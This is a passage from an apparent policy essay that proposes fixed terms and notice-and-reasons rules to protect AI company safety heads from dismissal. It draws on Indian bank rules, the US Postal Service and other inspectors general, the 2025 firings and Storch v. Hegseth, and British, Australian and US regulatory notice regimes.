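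| | Minimum term | Early removal | Notice to the RBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk chief, 2017 and 2025 rules | None | Board approval | Report of an early removal or transfer |
| Compliance chief, 2020 rules | Three years | Exceptional circumstances and prior board approval | In advance, with detailed reasons |
| Risk chief, 2026 draft | "Ordinarily" three years | Board approval | Within five working days, with reasons |
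| Compliance and audit heads, 2026 draft | "Ordinarily" three years | Board approval | At least five working days in advance |

The draft would give risk chiefs a minimum term for the first time. Compliance chiefs would lose some protection, because the draft drops the reference to exceptional circumstances and the word "ordinarily" leaves room for shorter appointments. Banks would also have to report the appointment of an interim risk chief and a risk chief's "exit", which presumably includes a resignation. Under a similar rule, an AI company that kept an acting safety head in place to avoid a board vote would have to report the appointment.

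Bank boards must still approve the appointment of risk and compliance chiefs under Reserve Bank of India (RBI) rules on board agendas that took effect in October 2026, according to Jain's *RBI streamlines bank board agenda to sharpen focus on strategy*.

Another part of the RBI's 2025 directions could weaken the protection in practice by telling the non-executive directors of private banks not to involve themselves in personnel matters, including appointments and transfers. The board still votes on a risk officer's removal, but a director who hears that the officer is under pressure has little freedom to step in before someone formally proposes removal. When the risk officer reports to the chief executive, the directions partly make up for this by having the board's risk committee meet the officer every quarter without the chief executive present. A rule for AI developers could say that directors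 may speak to the safety head and raise the safety head's concerns.

### How much a term can add

An example with invented numbers shows how a fixed term can keep a safety head in office. Suppose that each year there is a 0.3 chance, independent of earlier years, that the chief executive wants to remove the safety head, and that the safety head never chooses to leave. Under at-will employment, the chance that the safety head is still in office after three years is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.34. Under a three-year term that cannot be cut short, the chance is 1.

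India's rule for risk officers falls in between, because the board can approve an early removal. If the directors approve half of the chief executive's requests, the yearly chance of removal falls to 0.15 and the chance of lasting three years is 0.61. A board-vote rule with no term would give the same chance at that approval rate, so the term adds protection only if it makes directors more reluctant to approve removals. If it led them to approve one request in five, the chance of lasting three years would rise to 0.83.

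When the term ends, someone has to decide whether to renew it. If the chief executive makes this decision alone and refuses whenever a quarrel with the head of safety is unresolved, the result depends on how long quarrels last.

| Invented example | Still in post at the end of year three | Kept on for year four |
|---|---|---|
| At will | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Term holds, and the chief executive only remembers quarrels from year three | 1 | 0.70 |
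| Term holds, and half of all quarrels fade with each year that passes | 1 | 0.55 |
| Term holds, and the chief executive remembers every quarrel | 1 | 0.34 |
| Term holds and cannot be renewed | 1 | 0 |

If the chief executive still holds a disagreement against the safety head when the term ends, the fixed term delays the dismissal but does not make it less likely. The delay still has value because the safety head stays in office for the releases before then.

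The safety head's incentives change too. If half of the quarrels fade each year, a safety head who avoids any quarrel in the first year, perhaps by softening a report, raises the chance of renewal from 0.55 to 0.60. Doing so in the third and final year raises it from 0.55 to 0.79, so the temptation to keep quiet is about five times as strong. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one year at a time, so they face this final-year temptation every year.

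### The Postal Service's inspector general

The inspector general of the US Postal Service has a much longer term and a much stronger limit on removal. *Title 39* of the U.S. Code sets the term at seven years. Nine governors, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, direct the Postal Service with the postmaster general, who is its chief executive, and the deputy postmaster general. The governors choose the inspector general jointly with the Postal Regulatory Commission, the agency that regulates the Postal Service. The inspector general can be removed only for cause, with the written agreement of at least seven governors and three members of the commission. Until a 2022 law added the commission, the agreement of seven governors was enough. Congress rejected a seven-year term for inspectors general as a group.

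The postmaster general sits on the board but isn't one of the nine governors, so he or she has no vote on appointing or removing the inspector general. The Facebook order similarly keeps the chief executive out of the privacy committee's votes.

Removing the Postal Service's inspector general takes seven governors' votes, even when seats on the board are empty. In July 2025 the board had only five governors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Postal Service Board of Governors* (2025). The governors could not have removed the inspector general at that point, even for serious misconduct. An AI company's safety committee may have only four or five members, so one or two vacancies could cause the same problem. Requiring the votes of two-thirds of the members in office would avoid this, but a chief executive with influence over the board might then benefit from leaving seats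 empty.

Refusing to renew an inspector general's term is much easier than removing an inspector general. The inspector general's office, USPS OIG, describes the term as renewable, but the statute has no separate renewal procedure, so a second term presumably needs a new appointment by a majority of the governors in office and a majority of the commissioners in office. If every seat is filled, removing an inspector general in year six requires cause and the written agreement of ten people, but at the end of year seven, five governors or three commissioners could prevent a second term without giving a reason.

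A company can close this gap by requiring the same vote to refuse renewal as to remove the safety head, but this makes the appointment nearly permanent.

When Congress cut the governors' own terms from nine years to seven in 2006, it let sitting governors serve out their existing terms. Without a similar provision, a company could dismiss its safety head by shortening the term. Introducing a fixed term could also lead to the current safety head being replaced. When the RBI introduced its three-year minimum in 2020, it gave banks six months to run the new selection process and let them decide whether to reappoint the current compliance chief. An AI company adopting a term could avoid this risk by starting the term with the current safety head in the job.

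### Length, renewal and the chief executive's own tenure

A three-year term would cover several model releases at the current pace and would outlast most disputes. A seven-year term would expose the safety head to renewal pressure less often, but the industry changes a great deal in seven years. In 2019 OpenAI had just announced GPT-2, and neither its preparedness framework nor Anthropic's scaling policy existed before 2023.

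A single non-renewable term means the safety head doesn't have to please the company to be reappointed. They would still have to find another job afterwards, probably at the same company or a competitor. Dylan Scandinaro, for example, went from Anthropic to OpenAI. Someone who hopes for a product role at the company next year has much the same reason to avoid a quarrel as someone hoping for a second term. A few months' pay after the term ends would help a little.

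If the term is renewable, the chief executive shouldn't decide whether to renew it. The board committee that votes on removal could decide instead, with the term renewing unless the committee votes against it. At OpenAI the obvious choice is the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic it is the directors whom the Trust appoints. The committee would still hear the chief executive's view, and the more it deferred to that view, the more the pressure on the head of safety would return.

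The timing of the reappointment decision also matters. The RBI requires private banks to submit a proposal to reappoint a chief executive at least six months before the term ends, though it sets no such deadline for risk officers. Deciding six months early gives the company time to find a successor, and a safety head who has been turned down has little to lose by speaking frankly for the rest of the term. But it also means the safety head is most vulnerable to pressure earlier in the term, in the months before the decision. A company should at least avoid scheduling the decision just before a major release.

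Designers of public offices often set terms that outlast the person in charge. At the Postal Service, each of the nine governors' terms expires during an inspector general's seven years, so the governors who decide on renewal may not be the ones who made the appointment. This is harder to copy at an AI company, because its chief executive usually has no fixed term. Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk could each outlast several safety heads. A term is more useful when the chief executive changes, as at Google DeepMind in August 2026. The new chief executive would have to work with the existing safety head for a while, and would get to know that person's work before proposing a replacement. There would be no such period if the term ended in the same month, so a company could extend any term that would expire within a year of a change of chief executive.

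### Whether written terms hold

The best evidence on fixed terms comes from central banks, whose laws usually give the governor a term of several years. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compares these legal terms with how long governors actually stayed. In industrial countries, stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation. In developing countries it was not, but frequent changes of governor were associated with higher inflation. The usual interpretation is that the law was a fair guide to a governor's actual independence where governments generally followed it, and a poor guide elsewhere.

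The direction of causation is unclear, because a government may also dismiss a governor over high inflation. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2010), in *When Is a Central Bank Governor Replaced?*, found that high inflation makes a change of governor more likely, as do political instability and elections. A change also becomes more likely as more of the term passes, which suggests that terms have some effect.

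AI developers operate under courts that enforce contracts, so they are only loosely comparable to countries where governments ignore their own laws. At a company, a fixed term is more likely to fail because nobody goes to court. A safety head who is asked to resign may accept a settlement and leave, and directors who could object may prefer to avoid a public fight. A board that tried to stop a chief executive from removing a safety head early could also face pressure like that which brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. If central banks are any guide, the pressure would be strongest after a change of leadership or when the company was doing badly, perhaps after a change of owner or a failed product launch.

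Publishing the term is an easy way to make the company more likely to honor it, because breaking it would then do the company some harm. It also helps if someone other than the safety head can enforce the term. A term in a charter or a government order has this advantage, whereas the company and the safety head can agree to cancel one in an employment contract.

### What a term costs

The most obvious drawback of a fixed term is that a poor appointee stays. India's rules for risk officers limit this problem by letting the board end the term early. Under a rule like the Postal Service's, a safety head who is honest and hardworking but misses dangerous capabilities could keep the job for years, since it isn't clear that poor judgment counts as cause for removal.

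Skills also go out of date quickly. A person who was excellent at testing chatbots in 2023 may know little about containing agents that can break into other companies' systems. The safety head can learn and can hire people who know more, so outdated skills matter less in someone who manages a large team than in someone who runs the tests personally. They are still a reason to prefer a term of around three years to one of seven.

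Some good candidates may refuse a fixed term because they want a job they can leave without explanation. Legally, the term mostly binds the company, because an employee can usually resign. But a published end date makes any early exit look suspicious, even one for family reasons or a better offer, and researchers in this field get many offers. If several safety heads in a row left early for ordinary reasons, outsiders would also stop treating an early exit as a warning, which would make a forced departure easier to hide.

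## Notice and reasons to legislators: US inspectors general

If a notice rule also requires reasons, outsiders do not have to guess why a safety head left. US law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 of them at once without giving either. The lawsuit that followed is good evidence of how well such a rule works when the person it binds ignores it.

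### Watchdogs inside the agency

Congress has created more than 70 posts for inspectors general, and the president fills 36 of them with the Senate's consent, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025). Their offices audit programs to check whether the programs obey the law and achieve what Congress funded them to achieve, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). The offices also investigate allegations against employees, contractors and grantees. Every six months the inspector general reports on this work to the head of the agency, who must send the report to Congress within 30 days and may not edit it.

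The offices date from the Inspector General Act of 1978, which Congress passed after Watergate. According to *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, an investigation by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, no agency official may stop an inspector general from opening or carrying out an investigation or issuing a subpoena under the Act.

Like a safety head, an inspector general depends on the organization for documents and staff, and uses judgment about what to examine closely. But a safety head is easier to dismiss, because a chief executive who dislikes a safety finding can usually do it directly, while a cabinet secretary who dislikes an audit has to persuade the president to remove the inspector general. Inspectors general also have a legal channel to Congress, and safety heads have no comparable audience outside the company.

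A chief executive may also gain more from a quick dismissal, because a safety head may be holding up a product that the company wants to release next month, whereas inspectors general recommend changes, often after the money has been spent.

### From notice to reasons

The Inspector General Act lets the president dismiss an inspector general without proving misconduct. Congress rejected seven-year terms for inspectors general, so their protection became the president's duty to warn Congress of a removal and explain it. The Inspector General Reform Act of 2008 added the requirement to give Congress 30 days' notice.

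Trump removed five inspectors general in 2020, according to Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. He said he had lost confidence in two of them and rebuffed lawmakers who wanted a fuller explanation, according to The Washington Times (2025). Congress responded in 2022 with an amendment requiring the president to give "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for a removal, as quoted by Law & Crime.

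The 2022 wording matters because nobody can check a president's claim to have lost confidence in an inspector general. If the president instead wrote that the inspector general had missed the deadline for a particular audit, Congress could ask for the file. Similarly, a regulator would learn almost nothing if an AI company wrote "we are reorganizing research," but could ask for the tests if it wrote "she reported a dangerous capability that two later tests did not find." A company that had to give a reason that specific would also have to decide whether it was true.

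The 30 days' notice gives Congress time to ask questions before the inspector general leaves. But the law doesn't let Congress stop the dismissal, so the protection depends on the president expecting opposition from lawmakers.

### The dismissals of January 2025

Late on Friday, January 24, 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office sent 17 inspectors general identical two-sentence emails. Each said that the recipient's position was terminated "due to changing priorities," effective immediately. Agency heads then cut the inspectors general off from devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, a summary of the resulting case.

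The White House did offer something like a reason in public, calling the group "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" who had turned the justice system against their political enemies (Government Executive, 2025). Trump said that he did not know them and that they were "not my people". Neither remark described what any particular inspector general had done, so neither would have met the 2022 standard even if Trump had sent it to Congress a month earlier.

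Trump's dismissals in his first week could hardly have been reactions to audits of his new administration, but some later ones look more like retaliation. On February 10 the inspector general's office at the US Agency for International Development warned that staff cuts and a funding pause had weakened checks on $8.2 billion in unspent humanitarian aid. Trump dismissed the inspector general, Paul Martin, the next day. In November he dismissed Joe Allen, the Federal Housing Finance Agency's inspector general, who was preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with his office. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but specific reasons for each dismissal would have helped Congress judge whether it was retaliation.

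Pasternak counts 21 dismissals of inspectors general in the first year or so of Trump's second term. Barack Obama and Joe Biden each removed one for an alleged cause. Pasternak describes the rationale as extraordinarily weak in the few cases where Trump notified Congress.

### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the 17 dismissed inspectors general, led by Robert Storch of the Defense Department, sued in February 2025. They argued that Trump had broken the law by giving Congress neither notice nor case-specific reasons. They asked the court to declare the dismissals legally ineffective, stop officials from obstructing their work and award back pay.

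The government argued that the law did not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before removing inspectors general, according to Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al*. The government also argued that limits on his power to remove them conflicted with the Constitution.

Judge Ana Reyes ruled on September 24, 2025. She found it "obvious" that Trump had violated the Act, but she refused to reinstate anyone. Her reasoning went roughly like this:

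1. Reinstatement would take an injunction, a court order that tells someone to do something or to stop. A court grants one only to a plaintiff who shows irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot make good later.
2. If Trump had obeyed the law, the inspectors general would have worked for 30 more days. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm".
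3. If she reinstated them, Trump could notify Congress and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later. She had also pointed out in March that he could place them on leave in the meantime.

Reyes called the plaintiffs' arguments for reinstatement "compelling", according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*, but said that established case law bound her.

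Her reasoning shows a weakness in notice rules generally. The law guaranteed only a 30-day delay, so the court treated a breach as the loss of 30 days of work. A rule requiring good cause for removal would have protected the job itself, and a chief executive who broke it could not have cured the breach by sending a notice letter.

The test for irreparable harm also did not count the harm to Congress, which the notice was meant to inform, because Congress was not a plaintiff. It had lost its chance to question the dismissals before they took effect. Chuck Schumer and 28 other Democratic senators supported the inspectors general in a brief, a much weaker step than suing.

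The delay hurt the plaintiffs too. By the time Reyes ruled, eight months after the dismissals, Trump had nominated successors at four of the eight agencies, and one of them, Cheryl Mason, was already running the inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In October, weeks after the ruling, Trump dismissed the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, again without proper notice or any rationale.

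The docket showed no appeal as of late July 2026. Reyes had put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss officials. In July 2026, after that decision, she told both sides to prepare for motions on the remaining claims, which could lead to back pay. Eighteen months after the dismissals, no court had awarded the plaintiffs anything. If Reyes eventually limits back pay to the notice period, each plaintiff would receive about a month's salary. A similar award against an AI company would cost it far less than delaying a release.

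### Who replaced them

The Act covers how an inspector general leaves, but the choice of successor probably did more to change the offices. According to Pasternak, Government Executive found that six of the eight inspectors general Trump had appointed since January 2025 had held political or policy jobs in one of his administrations.

Mason, for example, had been a senior adviser to the VA secretary, Doug Collins, whose department she now audits. Collins's office complained that the watchdog's early public warnings about urgent problems were distracting senior staff, and she ended them. Draft reports obtained by NOTUS show that she removed sections about the effects of losing primary care physicians. Much of NOTUS's account comes from unnamed employees who disliked the changes, but Mason confirmed that she had ended the warnings and cut back briefings to Congress. She said that the warnings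 had been burdensome and had little impact, that her office remained independent, and that she alone made the final decisions.

Trump chose Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as the Labor Department's inspector general. D'Esposito later appeared with Trump at a campaign event. Soon after he arrived at the department, he dismissed the career official in charge of investigations, two people told NOTUS. That official had been leading an inquiry into the labor secretary. D'Esposito's office did not comment, and the White House described Trump's nominees as highly qualified.

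A failure of notice is a weaker explanation for these appointments, because the Senate could have refused to confirm the successors. It confirmed Mason, and in October 2025 it confirmed a former adviser to the director of national intelligence as the intelligence agencies' inspector general. An AI company's regulator would usually have no say in choosing the next safety head.

In October 2025, more than 75% of the 36 presidentially appointed inspector general posts, or at least 28, were still vacant. *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, from the ethics advocacy group CREW, gives a lower figure, possibly for a different date. In December 2026, Senate committees took up six more nominees in one week, before Democrats were due to take the majority in January, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes*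 (2026). The six posts were at the Interior, State, Education and Housing departments, NASA and the General Services Administration.

Acting inspectors general run offices while the permanent post is vacant, and they can be very vulnerable to being replaced. René Rocque, the acting head at the Education Department, told House committees on May 23, 2025, that the department was denying her office access to documents and interviews. Trump replaced her on June 4.

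The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 also limits how long an acting official may serve. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*, on the same Education Department post. This was another notice that carried no veto. A time limit on acting safety heads would be just as weak unless a board committee could fill the post when the limit expired.

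An administration can also put an ally beneath an acting head. In 2026 the Trump administration placed Dennis Kirk, who helped write the conservative policy plan Project 2025, inside the Interior Department's watchdog office, according to Common Dreams' *'A Fake and Fraudulent Watchdog'*. A notice rule that covers only the top post would not apply to such a placement.

### What happened to the offices' work

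The Partnership for Public Service found that watchdog offices in cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports between October 2025 and March 2026 than their 2020–2024 average. The three offices that lost the most staff also had the steepest declines in investigative reports.

| Office | Change in staff, December 2024 to May 2026 | Change in investigative reports |
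|---|---|---|
| Average cabinet department | −19% | −25% |
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

It is hard to tell how much of the decline came from the dismissals. Trump had dismissed 11 of 13 cabinet department inspectors general, leaving almost no departments for comparison. The administration was also cutting the offices' staff and budgets. A 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 took up nearly a quarter of the six months measured and could account for a good part of the average decline. The shutdown does not explain why the offices that lost the most staff had the largest declines, so staffing probably contributed too.

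At least one office reported strong results without its inspector general. By its own estimate, the Pentagon inspector general's office, which Storch had led, returned $8 to the government for every dollar it spent in the year to September 2025 (DoD Office of Inspector General 2026). Some of that money probably came from cases that began before he left.

A count of reports also does not show changes in their content. A VA report without its section on physician losses still counts as one report. Employees at several offices told NOTUS that colleagues were keeping quiet to avoid trouble, and an official at one office said staff feared consequences for writing what the inspector general did not want published. If a safety team softened its reports after a dismissal, a regulator that counted tests would not notice the change.

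### Trump v. Slaughter and the case for at-will removal

Supporters of at-will removal argue that it keeps government answerable to voters. Voters elect the president but not inspectors general, so if the president cannot remove an inspector general, voters have no way to get rid of one who does the job badly. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, made the constitutional case for the government in *Storch*.

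The Supreme Court adopted a broad version of this argument on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held, by six votes to three, that Congress had violated the Constitution by allowing the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the reasoning. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so anyone who uses part of that power must answer to the president, and the Court held that the president must therefore be able to remove them at will. They can "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president has this power, according to the Court's words as quoted by Texas Standard.

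The dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal, that the early history is far less clear than the majority claimed, and that the decision upset more than a century of practice. They also questioned the Court's exception for the Federal Reserve, which it based on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, because the administration had not let her argue her case before Trump dismissed her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

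*Slaughter* concerned commissioners who regulate private businesses, and its effect on inspectors general is uncertain. Requiring advance notice and reasons for a dismissal restricts a president less than a for-cause rule does, so the requirement could survive. The Court also left open whether Congress can still limit the removal of "inferior officers", who work under a superior other than the president.

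One trial judge has since said that it can. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026) considered the dismissal of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the government could legally remove only for cause and after notice and a chance to respond. He found her dismissal unlawful, reinstated her retroactively and ordered back pay up to the date in December when she accepted another job, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*.

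The Justice Department had rated Comey "outstanding" every year from 2019 to 2024. Unlike the inspectors general, she could be removed only for a good reason, so the judge could restore more than 30 days in the job.

The objection that removal protections also keep bad appointees in office applies here too, and it does not depend on the Constitution. If Congress had given inspectors general secure terms, Mason and D'Esposito would now have them, and a future president who thought them too close to the administration would struggle to replace them. At-will removal lets each president replace a predecessor's bad appointees.

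This is a good argument against making inspectors general very hard to remove, but a weaker one against requiring notice and reasons. Obama and Biden each removed an inspector general while a notice rule was in force. A president who explains a dismissal is also easier to hold to account than one who gives only two sentences about priorities.

### What carries over to an AI company

The constitutional argument does not apply to companies. It concerns the powers of the president, whereas a chief executive's powers come from the company's board and governing documents. Notice and reasons may be close to the most that Congress can require of a president, but a company can adopt stronger protections that Congress may no longer be able to give federal officials, including a for-cause rule.

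The accountability argument applies only partly to AI developers. The president has no superior in the executive branch, but a chief executive answers to a board. If the board can dismiss the safety head, the safety head also answers to the board. The argument is stronger at a company whose chief executive controls the board, but that chief executive also answers to almost nobody.

*Slaughter* could still affect AI companies indirectly if a federal commission received the notices about safety heads. The president could probably now dismiss the commission's members at will, so they might hesitate to challenge a company the president favored. The same is true of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the order that protects Meta's compliance officers. The president cannot dismiss a state attorney general, which is a reason to send the notice to a state as well. Caputo's main model, the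 Federal Reserve, has fared better than the other independent agencies.

The most important lesson for companies is that the protection notice gives depends on the recipient's willingness to act. Congress has far more power over a president than a regulator is likely to have over an AI company's staffing. It can hold hearings, withhold money and reject nominees. It has used some of this power to protect the inspectors general, for example by declining, on average, to make the budget cuts the administration requested. But it did not impose consequences serious enough to prevent further dismissals, and a bill to abolish the council that coordinates the inspectors general has been moving through the House with Republican support.

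Party loyalty is the obvious explanation, since the president's party controlled both chambers. A regulator might lack interest for other reasons, such as a small staff, little technical knowledge or a wish to keep a large employer in the state. The Senate's change of majority in January 2027 will partly test the party loyalty explanation, because the rule will be the same but the Senate will have more reason to use it.

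The rule on irreparable harm also applies outside cases against presidents. If a safety head sued over a missing notice, a court could likewise decide that the company owes a month's pay rather than reinstatement. Declaring in advance that a dismissal without notice has no effect might not be enough to get the job back, because the inspectors general argued that their dismissals were ineffective and still did not return to work.

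A company or legislature could instead impose a consequence that does not depend on reinstatement. The simplest would bar the company from releasing a new frontier model until it had given notice and the 30 days had passed. A chief executive who dismissed a safety head to release a model sooner would gain nothing by skipping the notice, and would lose at least a month by giving it. The rule would need an exception for urgent security fixes, and companies would object that an ordinary dismissal for poor work could delay an unrelated product. That could happen, but a company could reduce the delay by naming a qualified successor early and giving notice well before a release.

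As with a fixed term, it helps if someone other than the safety head can enforce the notice rule. A regulator that could go to court over a missing notice could argue that it had itself lost the chance to ask questions while the safety head still had access to the evidence.

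## Notice to regulators when a risk or compliance chief is dismissed

Financial firms send dismissal notices to their supervisor, the public authority that oversees them day to day. A supervisor should be a better recipient than Congress because its examiners already know the firm and it can demand records, fine the firm, or refuse to approve the next executive. It also has no party loyalty to the chief executive, though it may have other reasons to stay quiet.

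A notice makes a dismissal harder for the chief executive, who has to expect questions about it, though it can't stop one. It gives the supervisor a reason to ask those questions while people still remember what happened. It also makes it easier for the departing risk chief to talk to the supervisor, because answering questions about a departure the firm has already reported is much more ordinary than calling unprompted, which is whistleblowing.

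### When the notice comes, what it contains and who writes it

If the notice arrives before the dismissal takes effect, the supervisor can interview the person while they still have their files and staff, and can privately raise any concerns with the firm. Firms dislike giving advance notice because the news can leak and because someone suspected of fraud should lose access at once. A rule can deal with suspected fraud by letting the firm suspend the person on full pay as soon as it gives notice.

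A supervisor that receives advance notice of a dismissal and does nothing will look as though it approved the dismissal if the firm later fails. That prospect might make supervisors more careful, or it might make them prefer not to be told.

A supervisor who receives a notice without reasons learns only that the post has changed hands. This is still useful when there is a pattern, such as three compliance chiefs in two years. Specific reasons give the supervisor something to check, as they would have given Congress, and the firm will find it hard to change them later in court.

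Most rules require only the firm to notify the regulator, so the regulator gets the firm's account of the dismissal. The dismissed officer could correct it, but has often signed a severance agreement and hopes to work in the industry again. Requiring the officer to write to the regulator too would help, because a firm can hardly call a compulsory statement disloyal.

### The rules for banks and trading platforms

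The Basel Committee text calls for a bank to disclose publicly that it has removed its chief risk officer, but to give the reasons only to its supervisor. This protects the officer's reputation and lets the bank be franker than it would be in a press release. The text sets no deadline, and it applies only when the bank has "removed" the officer, so a bank could read it as not covering a resignation under pressure.

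Britain has much more detailed rules. At a bank, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees the head of compliance, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the chief risk officer. Both regulators require the firm to send a notice, Form C, within ten business days after a senior manager permanently leaves the role. The FCA lists resignation, dismissal, retirement and death among the ways of leaving, so a bank can't avoid the notice by persuading someone to resign.

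Some departures need a fuller, "qualified" Form C. These include any dismissal or suspension, a resignation while the firm or a regulator is investigating the manager, and anything else that might affect the regulator's view of whether the manager is fit for such a job. The firm must tell the regulator as soon as practicable that it will submit a qualified form. Under FCA guidance, it should do this within one business day where possible. A phone call is enough, but the firm should speak to its usual contact, because a voicemail probably won't count.

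One weakness of the qualified form as a protection for risk officers is that it focuses on what the departing manager may have done wrong, because it is meant to keep unfit managers from moving to another firm. A risk officer who resigns after losing an argument about lending, and whom nobody is investigating, would usually leave on an ordinary Form C, which doesn't require the firm to mention the argument. A version for safety heads would also need to collect information about the company, such as whether the person had opposed a release in the past year.

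Several surrounding rules make the British notice stronger than it looks:

- The duty to inform the FCA applies whatever the firm and the manager have agreed about the exit, and firms should not sign agreements that conflict with it. Failing to disclose relevant information may be a crime.
- The firm has to send the FCA a revised statement of responsibilities when a senior manager's duties change significantly, so a bank that strips its compliance chief of half the job should have to report that too.
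- A successor generally needs the regulator's approval before starting. A bank that dismissed its compliance chief for being difficult would soon have to ask the same regulator to approve a replacement.

The regulator's power to approve a successor probably matters more than the notice form, because the bank wants that approval just when the regulator has questions about the dismissal.

In Australia, a bank or insurer that removes its chief risk officer must discuss the reasons with the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) within ten business days. The board risk committee must endorse the removal beforehand. Both duties are in APRA's governance standard, *Prudential Standard CPS 510* (2023), which also requires each firm to have such a committee. APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 220 Risk Management* (2019) gives the officer, who reports to the chief executive, regular and unfettered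 access to the board. It requires a firm to tell APRA within ten business days about a significant breach of its risk framework, but not about the officer's removal. A dismissal that left the firm without an independent risk function might count as a breach, though the firm would be the one to judge.

APRA is rewriting these rules. Allens' *APRA's most significant governance reforms in years are now open for consultation* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives January 2028 as the start date for a new CPS 510 and describes stricter requirements on governance and conflicts of interest. According to Guerdon Associates' *From box-ticking to board strategy*, the proposals would also remove most of the separate notifications firms send about "responsible persons", the senior people they have to vet. Supervisors evidently find many routine notices not worth the paperwork, which is a reason to limit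 any rule for AI developers to one or two posts.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates markets in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. Swap data repositories, which store records of these trades, must notify the CFTC within two business days of removing a chief compliance officer, according to FindLaw's text of the regulation. The repository's board must approve the removal. The same deadline applies when a repository appoints a new compliance chief, even an interim one. Neither notice needs to include a reason.

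Until 2021, the CFTC allowed only a majority of a swap trading platform's board to remove its compliance chief. Under the current rule, which CustomsMobile's *Core Principle 15* reproduces, either the board or the chief executive can do so, and the platform must still notify the CFTC within two business days. In its explanation, available on govinfo, the agency said the chief executive is often better placed than the board to oversee a compliance chief day to day. It thought the officer would remain independent "to an appropriate degree". It cited a supporting comment from WMBAA, a trade association for the brokers who run such platforms.

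This leaves a bare notice as the main protection. The notice has some value because, under another rule, the compliance chief signs an annual report to the CFTC that neither the board nor the chief executive may alter. If a platform dismisses its compliance chief a month before the report is due, the agency learns from the notice that someone else will sign it, and can ask the former chief what they would have written.

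| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel principles | Removal of the risk chief | None set | Discussed with the supervisor |
| UK, ordinary form | Any permanent departure | Ten business days after | Little detail |
| UK, qualified form | Dismissal, suspension or doubts about fitness | Early warning, within one business day where possible | Facts bearing on the manager's fitness |
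| US swap platforms and repositories | Removal or appointment | Two business days after | None |

### The auditor's letter

When a listed company's outside auditor leaves, a rule in American securities law is designed to get an account from both the company and the auditor. Like a safety head, an auditor sometimes has to tell the people paying it something they don't want to hear. The company must report the departure to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days, under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the public notice of an important event.

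The company must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and whether the board or its audit committee approved the decision. It must also describe any disagreement from roughly the previous two years, settled or not, about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, if it was serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had it not been settled. The company then gives the auditor a copy of these statements and asks it for a letter to the SEC saying whether it agrees with them and, if not, where it differs. The company must publish that letter.

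Most of these letters are a sentence or two of agreement, because auditors want other clients and the definition of a disagreement leaves out a lot of ordinary friction. But when an auditor gives reasons for leaving, the effect can be large. In October 2024 Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, disclosed that Ernst & Young had resigned because it was no longer willing to be associated with the financial statements that management had prepared. The company said it disagreed with the decision. Its shares fell about a third that day. A special committee of its board later said it had found no evidence of misconduct, so one side's account can also do a lot of damage before anyone has checked it.

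The rule would be easy to copy for a safety head. The company would describe any disagreement with the safety head in the past year about whether a model was safe to release, including resolved ones, and the safety head would confirm or correct the description. Some of this could not be public, because describing how a model helps with biological weapons is itself dangerous. A regulator could receive both accounts in full, and the public could receive a shorter version.

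A safety head is in a weaker position than an accounting firm. Ernst & Young has thousands of clients and a professional duty to protect its name, while an individual who contradicts a former employer may have only a handful of other places to work. The individual's position is weaker still if the company can decide what happens to their unvested shares. The letter should therefore be compulsory, and the company should have to settle the person's pay before either side writes.

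### HBOS

Giving a supervisor information does not ensure that it will act. HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001 from Halifax and the Bank of Scotland, is the best-known case in which a supervisor knew that a bank had dismissed a member of its risk staff and that the person disputed the reason.

Paul Moore ran the bank's group regulatory risk department. He warned directors that its sales culture was outrunning its controls, and in 2004 its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him. Moore said he was dismissed because of his warnings. He brought a legal claim and settled it on terms that kept him from discussing it. In February 2009, after the bank had nearly collapsed and Lloyds had taken it over, he described these events in evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee.

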